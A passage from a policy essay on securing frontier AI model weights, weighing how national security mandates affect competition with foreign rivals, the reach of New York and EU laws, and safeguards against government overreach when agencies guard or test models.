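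Foreign competition is a stronger objection. If a law makes one company in the example adopt strong security but doesn't bind its foreign rival, the company's payoff falls from 25 to 20, while the rival's rises from 25 to 50. National rules can therefore worsen the international race even though they solve the problem between domestic companies. The loss depends on how much the rules slow research, so there is a good case for first making compulsory the measures that slow it least, and subsidising those that slow it more.

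Some foreign developers would also have to comply. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in the state, and the EU's covers those sold in Europe, wherever the developer is. A foreign company that stays out of those markets escapes both laws. Better security at the companies they cover would still make it harder for that company to catch up by theft, which is part of the reason for the rules.

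Some people may fear that a government that guards AI models will end up controlling them. This is a serious concern with a state-owned data centre, since the agency that decides who may enter the building could also delay a company's work or demand access to its model. Regular attacks by the NSA would give it detailed knowledge of each company's weaknesses, which it might want to keep for its own use. Government custody also doesn't guarantee safety. IAPS notes that attackers frequently breach high-security government systems, and the stolen clearance files that Ladish mentions came from the US government.

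Legal limits could reduce these risks. The law that funds the tests could require testers to report every weakness to the company and delete their own records of it once the company has fixed it. Companies could keep the encryption keys to any weights they store at a government site, so that officials would control physical access but could not run the models. A court or an independent inspector would need to enforce these limits, because a company that depends on the government for its security may be reluctant to complain.
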